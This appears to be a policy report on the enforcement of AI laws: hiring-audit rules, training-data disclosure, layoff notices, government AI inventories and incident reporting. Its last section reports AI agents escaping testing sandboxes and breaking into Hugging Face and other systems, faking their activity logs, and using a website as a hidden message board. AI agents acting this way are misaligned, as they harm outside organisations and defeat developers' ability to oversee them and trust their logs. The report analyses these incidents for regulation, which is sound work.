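*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the largest search for the documents that the law requires. In late 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ in retail or restaurant work.

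Wright and colleagues could not tell which of these employers the law covered, so they do not conclude that about 95% of them broke it. They coined the term "null compliance" for this problem and give seven possible reasons for a missing document. The table applies the law and the 2023 rule to each reason.

| Why the searchers found nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
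| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
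| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law has therefore changed some companies' behaviour without fines, but nobody can tell from a careers page whether an employer has given up its software or is hiding it.

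Some evidence suggests that employers are hiding unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

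A company with a bad audit result has good reason to keep it private, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit that might cost far more than the city's fines. Complying therefore exposes the company to costs well beyond the auditor's bill, so the fines deter less than their size suggests.

### What the published audits contain

Audits that employers do publish often reveal little about bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every one they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching they had 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. (Some of that software would fall outside the law.)

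At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with the figure of nine in 386 than it seems to, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and counts if any one of them is low. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

A bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have:

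selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In DCWP's example, x is 250. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27. On the extreme assumption that the unknown applicants all belonged to one group and were all rejected, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure is 28% if the unknown applicants are instead spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. So missing data could hide a good deal of discrimination, though probably not in most cases.

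The rule allows auditors to use test data instead of real hiring data when an employer has too few applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which could hardly reveal bias in the tool. Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies and several kinds of job. JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain some of the same results, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the report. Pooling could also hide bias in one type of job behind better results in another. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found tools that passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

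Many of these weaknesses are legal under the 2023 rule, so an inspector could do nothing about them. Others are probable breaches that anyone could spot by reading the reports. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which suggests that some employers had skipped the annual audit, though others may have stopped using the tool.

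The law places duties only on employers, but vendors usually hold the data and run the software. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

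DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's general helpline, which misrouted 75% of their calls about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. A low number of recorded complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

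The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's compliance check of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Some may not be breaches, but differences of opinion can't easily explain so large a gap. DCWP had reached its decisions without using its formal workbook for these reviews or the technical help it could request from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

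All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. DCWP's review therefore could not have caught an employer that had not published an audit.

### The department's reply and its new commissioner

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training, and agreed to consult the technology office regularly, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply,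 work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The department's second argument is weak. Under null compliance, outsiders cannot produce evidence of widespread violations, and DCWP had just declined to look for that evidence itself.

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* credits the data division with helping to recover $131.5 million for delivery workers. In a speech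 reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine said the city's AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws.

It remains unclear how much of this new capacity will go to enforcing Local Law 144. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in mid-2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

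### What more staff would have fixed

The department lacked expertise. In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Levine's predecessor told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given the department no new resources when the law passed. A specialist who understood impact ratios would probably have found many of the 17 potential problems, though someone also needed time to follow up the results. But the technology office could have supplied some of the expertise without new hiring, so at least part of this failure was procedural. The misrouted calls were almost entirely a procedural failure, since a better helpline script would have helped more than another investigator waiting for complaints.

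The department was not short of inspectors overall. A business lobby counted about 211,000 inspection activities by the department in roughly the same period. That count may be inflated, since the lobby represents inspected businesses and has an interest in a large number, and an "activity" may be a brief visit or one of several entries for the same shop. Inspectors who check price labels also may not be able to judge a statistical audit. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the department could have spared someone to read careers pages. At the students' limit of 30 minutes per employer, one person could search all 391 in about five weeks. The decision not to do so seems to reflect the department's priorities more than a lack of staff.

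Better procedures would still have brought in few complaints. DCWP has closed 4,596 cases since 2017 under the Freelance Isn't Free Act, which requires clients to pay freelancers on time. Freelancers know when a client hasn't paid, but job applicants are supposed to learn about hiring software from a notice, which is one of the things violators leave out. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices, but people can report a missing notice only if they learn about the tool some other way.

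The department's powers are harder to assess. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both can be right, because the law does not require DCWP to wait for a complaint and lets city lawyers ask a court to order compliance, but does not specifically empower the department to obtain a company's records. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but mainly when describing consumer protection cases. The Comptroller's staff found that DCWP had barely used its formal investigative procedures, so a lack of powers probably did not stop many cases in the first two years. It could become a problem if the department starts pursuing employers that refuse to cooperate.

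The law's narrow scope would limit even a well-staffed and determined department. Suppose it had hired five investigators and written to all 391 employers in the Cornell study. If they answered like the 26 that replied to Consumer Reports, about 345 would say that the law did not apply to them. To test each answer, an investigator would have to find out how managers had weighed the software's score against everything else. At the 25 cases a year assumed earlier for each investigator, the five would need nearly three years to check them all, and an employer could change how much weight it gave the score in the meantime.

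Scope is therefore the most likely binding constraint on this law. The evidence is not conclusive, because DCWP never tried a serious search and some employers might have admitted they were covered after receiving an official letter. DCWP could find out at little expense by sending a few dozen such letters.

### The amendment that would change most

Wright and colleagues recommend defining a covered tool by its purpose. The law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. In the earlier example, the company would need an audit whether the score counted for 40% or 30% of its decision. In most cases, an investigator could determine whether a tool is covered by looking at a software contract or asking for a demonstration, without reconstructing how managers made decisions.

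This would remove the most common excuse, but some null compliance would remain, because an employer that posts no audit on its careers page might still be one that uses no such software. The city could close most of this gap by also requiring larger employers to file a short statement with DCWP saying whether they use a covered tool. Failing to file would then itself be a breach.

A broader definition would have drawbacks. Many more employers would have to pay for audits, including some whose software has little influence on who gets hired, and Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 firms producing the published audits. The new audits would have the same missing data and unhelpful pooling unless the city also tightened the rules on their content. Companies with poor results would still have reason to fear lawsuits. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour, which would protect employers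 from some liability for what they publish, could reduce that fear, though it might also make it harder for applicants to challenge real discrimination.

State legislators have proposed bills that would also cover tools that do not play the predominant role in a decision and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Applicants would still need to learn that an employer had used a tool on them before they could sue, so the broader scope would probably do more than a right to sue on its own.

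## Disclosure rules

Local Law 144 is partly a disclosure rule, and it works badly largely because employers decide in private whether it covers them. Rules on AI training data have a clearer scope, and most large developers have published something, but it is hard to check whether what they published is true.

### The steps of a disclosure duty

Under a disclosure rule, a company has to decide whether the rule covers it, gather the facts and publish them. The agency then has to check that the company published something and, separately, that the content is true.

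An AI developer may need to do a lot of work to gather the facts it must disclose. It may have bought data from a vendor that got the data from someone else, and the engineers who filtered a dataset two years ago may not have recorded what they removed. Publishing the facts takes little staff time, but it can give other people grounds to sue.

Checking whether a summary is true takes an agency far more time than checking whether it has been published. Suppose an agency oversees 100 AI models. If an official needs half an hour to find each model's summary and see whether every heading is filled in, the whole job takes 50 hours. If two specialists need three weeks each to check the content of one summary, that takes 240 hours. Checking all 100 would take 24,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time for a year. The three weeks is a guess, but even if each specialist needed only three days,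 checking the content would take almost 100 times as many hours as checking publication.

Without the developer's help, even specialists might not be able to determine whether a model was trained on a particular book. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model can have learned from a book without ever reproducing a passage, so failing to extract the text proves little. Extracting it is not conclusive either, because models can complete passages word for word that were not in their training data. An investigator would therefore need the training data, and would still have to establish that the developer had handed over all of it.

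### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data behind any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022, and it lists 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Developers must give their data sources and the approximate number of data points. They must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

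Legislators wanted the bill to let Californians make informed choices about AI products. Shen and colleagues recount that companies objected that it was vague and threatened their trade secrets. In response, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for the required summary. The attorney general can probably sue under California's unfair competition law, which also gives private parties a narrow right to sue. The penalty under that law is up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 does not say how to count violations, so the total for one missing summary could be higher, but a copyright case is a much greater risk to a developer. A detailed summary could help the other side in such a case, so the developer has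 a good reason to write a vague one.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures by the time Shen and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's short document lists broad types of source, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google's single brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledges that datasets "may include" copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every category. So publication went fairly well among the best-known companies, even without a designated enforcer. But the law covers developers of any size, and nobody has a complete list of the smaller ones.

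xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued instead. It argued that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

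Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in disclosure laws. One is to assume that the facts developers must disclose serve the law's purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether Google used her book cannot tell from Google's statement. She would need a yes-or-no answer about that particular book, and neither AB 2013 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to give one.

Disclosure rules need strong enforcement, because companies cannot be assumed to comply fully and truthfully without it. Even when companies comply, disclosure may not change what they do. If every good model has learned from much of the public web, a customer who objects to this has no better product to switch to. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since a company is less likely to be penalised for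 declaring too much than too little. Google's phrase "may include" offers similar protection, because a statement that broad can hardly be false.

Shen and colleagues advise legislators not to require facts that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them. This may go too far, because a specific statement carries some risk for a developer even if no agency can check it. In at least one copyright case, a court has let the plaintiffs inspect a developer's training data, and a former employee could also expose a lie. That risk would be a reason to demand specific statements, which AB 2013 fails to do.

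### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a standard template. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply to new models. Models already on the market have until August 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The AI Office, the named enforcer, can check compliance, but the Commission will not audit the content of the summaries. It can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

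Outside researchers have done much of the detailed reading of public summaries of AI training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). When enforcement began in August 2026, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 missing.

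The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one fell from 66% to 63%. The comparison is rough because the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary and developers keep releasing models. There are signs that enforcement matters. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its later list of summaries also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

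The lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
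| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small or publicly backed projects get most of the best grades. These projects show that a developer can write a detailed summary, although they also tend to have simpler datasets and less to fear from copyright owners. The grades measure how much people who want to exercise their rights, such as writers and artists, can learn from a summary, but not whether the summary is true, which the lab cannot check.

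The template makes omissions easier to prove. It has a field for the websites developers collected data from, and in August AIAL found that none had named them. Many said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. An official can spot an empty field in minutes and demand that the developer fill it. AB 2013 has no template, so a Californian official would first have to argue about how much detail "high-level" requires.

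Some of the other problems waste the time of anyone who checks the summaries. The lab found some on obscure help pages, and Google had published a single document for a whole family of models whose training differed significantly. Requiring every developer to file on a central website would make the summaries easier to find, but it would not make them less vague.

### New York's question about layoffs

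New York State requires employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state's Department of Labor added a question to the notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box has to name the technology.

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed layoff notices by May 2026, and none had ticked the box for job losses caused by AI or automation. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI. Yet employers across the country had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026, or 21% of the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

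Chance is an unlikely explanation for so many blank boxes. If AI or automation had contributed to only 2% of the layoffs, and every company had answered honestly, the probability of no positive answers among 160 would be

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 4%

The 21% is not a reliable benchmark, however. It counts jobs instead of companies, so a few large technology firms could account for much of it. It also relies on the reasons employers give in public, which could be wrong because a company may like to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. What the company tells a labour department could also be wrong, because it has little to gain from reporting that software replaced its workers.

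The department has no good way to find out whether automation contributed to a layoff. The state did not amend its layoff law when it added the question, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. The form does not define automation or specify how much it must have contributed to a layoff to count. Even with perfect definitions, an investigator would have to work out whether the company would have kept the workers without the software. Managers may disagree about that, and a company that cuts staff during a bad year can truthfully point to the economy. Hiring more inspectors would therefore do little to help the department establish the cause.

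California's new law, SB 951, solves only the first of these problems. From July 2027, employers will have a clear legal duty to disclose when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that legislators left the penalties unchanged, and the state will still depend on employers' own accounts of why they laid people off.

A bill in New York would require employers to describe the tasks they are automating and name the vendor of the AI system. These facts are easier to check because an investigator could compare them with a software contract. But the employer would still have to answer the hardest question, whether AI caused a "substantial part" of the job losses, before the duty applied.

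### Governments that disclose their own AI use

Governments have done poorly at disclosing their own use of AI, although disclosure should be easier for them. They have less reason to protect trade secrets, and senior officials can order their subordinates to answer.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how far US federal agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. They searched public sources in October and November 2022 and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. They found no clear evidence either way for more than half. Agencies may have done some of this work without announcing it, so the true rate could be higher.

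Only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so, and the Department of Energy's plan had "None" under every heading. Inventories of AI uses were also missing or incomplete. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies that earlier research had found using AI, 23 had published no inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three of its offices, although another office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

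Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders. Vague instructions made things worse, because the White House had not explained which agencies the orders covered or whether an agency without any AI had to file an empty inventory. The result was null compliance inside government, since a missing inventory could mean either that an agency had no AI or that it had ignored the order.

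Staff shortages were apparently not always the main obstacle. After the Stanford researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation within about eight months. Some may already have been working on one, but an agency that can respond so soon after public criticism probably had enough staff to do it earlier. The White House budget office has extra authority over all but one of these agencies, so pressure from above may have helped. Congress has also written the inventories into law. Siegel Singh reports that most agencies had published one by early 2026, though the government had still not produced a promised template.

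California's inventory, conducted through two emails, found no high-risk systems. The state published the required report, so a check for missing documents would have found nothing wrong. But the law covers systems that "assist or replace" officials' discretionary decisions, and Siegel Singh's counterexamples include software that processes documents to decide who is eligible for health insurance. An agency can answer "no" to an email in seconds, so the department would have learned more by searching the state's software purchases.

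New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. In August 2026 the State Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The Office of Technology and Innovation replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and only an independent count could show how many tools are missing. The city was supposed to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. It had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work by the time the City & State article appeared.

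The city's consumer department was supposed to consult the office in charge of technology about hiring software. That office can hardly advise others on checking disclosures if it does not check the ones it receives.

Governments buy most of their AI and depend on vendors to describe it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a disclosure form with 23 open questions that more than 300 American public bodies use, drawing on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Vendors often treated the form as advertising and left out details of how they had designed and tested their systems. The coalition of governments that runs the scheme mostly checks that a form is complete and leaves each buyer to judge its accuracy. Unlike a regulator, a buyer can refuse to pay until the vendor has demonstrated the product.

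### Hospital prices and food labels

An older disclosure rule gives a better idea of what enforcement can achieve over several years. Since January 2021, US hospitals have had to post a file of their prices, including the rates they negotiate with each insurer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, enforces the rule. It knows which hospitals exist, so it does not have to decide whom the rule covers.

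The maximum penalty in the first year was $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, which a large hospital could easily afford. In 2022 the agency raised the maximum for the largest hospitals to $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year, and that June it imposed its first fines, on two hospitals in Georgia. The agency's own reviews of hospital websites found that 27% met the requirements in 2021 and 70% in 2022. Higher penalties probably contributed, but it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the fines. Hospitals had also had more time to prepare after a first year of dealing with the pandemic, and the agency was sending them warnings.

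Stricter reviewers found much lower compliance. The health department's inspector general estimated in November 2024 that 46% of hospitals were failing to meet the rule. The share that the campaign group Patient Rights Advocate counted as fully compliant fell from 36% in July 2023 to 21% in November 2024, even though a standard file format had become compulsory that July. The group objected that many files contained percentages or formulas instead of the dollar prices patients needed. A standard format lets a computer find gaps in thousands of files, but someone still has to make hospitals provide useful figures.

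The Medicare agency had also done little to check whether the prices were right. The Government Accountability Office reported in October 2024 that the agency did not know whether hospitals' data was complete and accurate enough to use, and recommended that it find out. After almost four years, a national agency with a full list of hospitals and the power to impose large fines was still mainly checking whether hospitals had published their prices.

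Food labels are much older, and regulators have struggled with their accuracy too. Shen and colleagues report that when the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice without the manufacturer's help, but no comparable test exists for a developer's training data. AI agencies should therefore expect to do worse than the FDA at checking disclosures unless they have access to developers' records.

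### Which duties a weak agency can police

An agency with few staff can enforce a publication rule if it has a list of the companies covered and the rule specifies each item they must publish. The rule must also require companies to answer "none" where they have nothing to report, so that a missing answer is always a breach. The EU's training-data summaries come close to meeting these conditions for large developers. California's AB 2013 could also come close if the state named an enforcer and adopted a template. The notices to candidates under New York City's Local Law 144 could not, because the city does not know which employers use the software.

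Accurate disclosure is harder to enforce than disclosure itself, but a weak agency can sometimes do it if someone else holds a matching record. An official can compare a hospital's price file with patients' bills or with the negotiated rates that insurers publish. Similarly, a government's list of AI systems should match its purchase records. The agency needs staff to make these comparisons, but they only have to check a sample and do not have to be AI specialists.

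For claims about what training data contains, no such record exists outside the company, apart from the licences held by those who sold it data. A small agency could examine one or two developers a year in depth, if the law gave it access and it could hire or borrow the expertise, but it could not verify the claims of the rest. A duty that depends on a company's motives, such as answering New York's question about layoffs, would be even harder to enforce, because full access to the company's files might not settle the answer.

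## Incident reporting rules

Unlike a disclosure rule, an incident reporting rule applies only after something has gone wrong, and the agency often doesn't know that it has. Someone at the company has to notice the event, recognise that the law covers it and file a report. The agency then has to sort the report, investigate the event and warn others who could suffer the same failure.

As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026. The first serious test of these rules came that summer, when AI agents at several developers escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems.

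### Who must report what

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is when a model, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

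The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that New York's bill covered hacking that merely had the potential to cause serious harm, while California had limited its reporting duty to cases of physical harm. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, now use essentially California's definition with a shorter deadline.

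The EU AI Act has a single definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) criticises for leaving many of its terms vague. The definition lists four harms, any one of which makes an incident serious (*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, 2024). But the Act has separate reporting duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) and for high-risk systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide, gives the deadlines for high-risk systems as 2 to 15 days.

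| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or a similar body for 24-hour reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state's new AI office |
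| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The same four harms | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |

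Orrick notes one exception to the last row. For AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, the reports go to that office instead.

### Noticing the event

A deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The date of discovery can also be disputed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the break-in.

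Outsiders have found several other incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the attacked companies and developers' own announcements. It recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Both would help, because a company attacked by an unidentified agent does not know whom to report, and investigators can do little once the logs are gone.

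Incidents involving high-risk systems will often be harder to notice. If hiring software wrongly rejects too many older applicants, no single event reveals the problem. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and the software's developer, which has the duty to report, may see none.

### Recognising it as reportable

In August 2026 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local also quotes the office as saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The first three kinds of incident in the law did not apply because nobody had died or been hurt.

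The fourth kind is less clear. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, though KQED reports that the law excludes this sort of evaluation. The research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law leaves the developer to decide that first. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape has yet clearly met the American definition.

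The EU's definition is broader but also uncertain. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers the Hugging Face incident, which caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it does, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Because specialists disagree about the most public case so far, a company's lawyers can defend either reporting or not reporting a smaller one.

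OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. It told the AI Office about Hugging Face but filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesman confirmed this in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outside researchers discovered the incident and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. It also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Neither omission is necessarily a breach, since the events may have been too minor to require a report. But the AI Office can judge that only if it learns of the events, and it learned of the RubyGems incident because of the researchers.

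A larger agency could write clearer guidance but could not broaden a narrow statute. While considering SB 53, California's legislature dropped the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, according to a State Assembly analysis. Legislators would probably have to pass a new law to cover escapes that injure nobody. OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### What companies have filed

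California has not published a count of the reports it has received. SB 53 requires the emergency office to issue an anonymised annual summary, but only from January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A count of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that companies had failed to report some that did, which would be another case of null compliance. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

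The EU has not published a total either. OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face is the best-documented filing, and it led to considerable further work. The AI Office judged the documents it had received from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The first requests to leading developers included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot escape from, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

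By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An agency that still has to ask a developer for its number of incidents cannot have received a report on every one, though some may have been too small to need one.

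The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December, although some news articles call these questions an investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

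### Whether the Act covers escapes from testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the law therefore does not cover these incidents, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer had put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny, which summarises the dispute, also quotes an unnamed Commission official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

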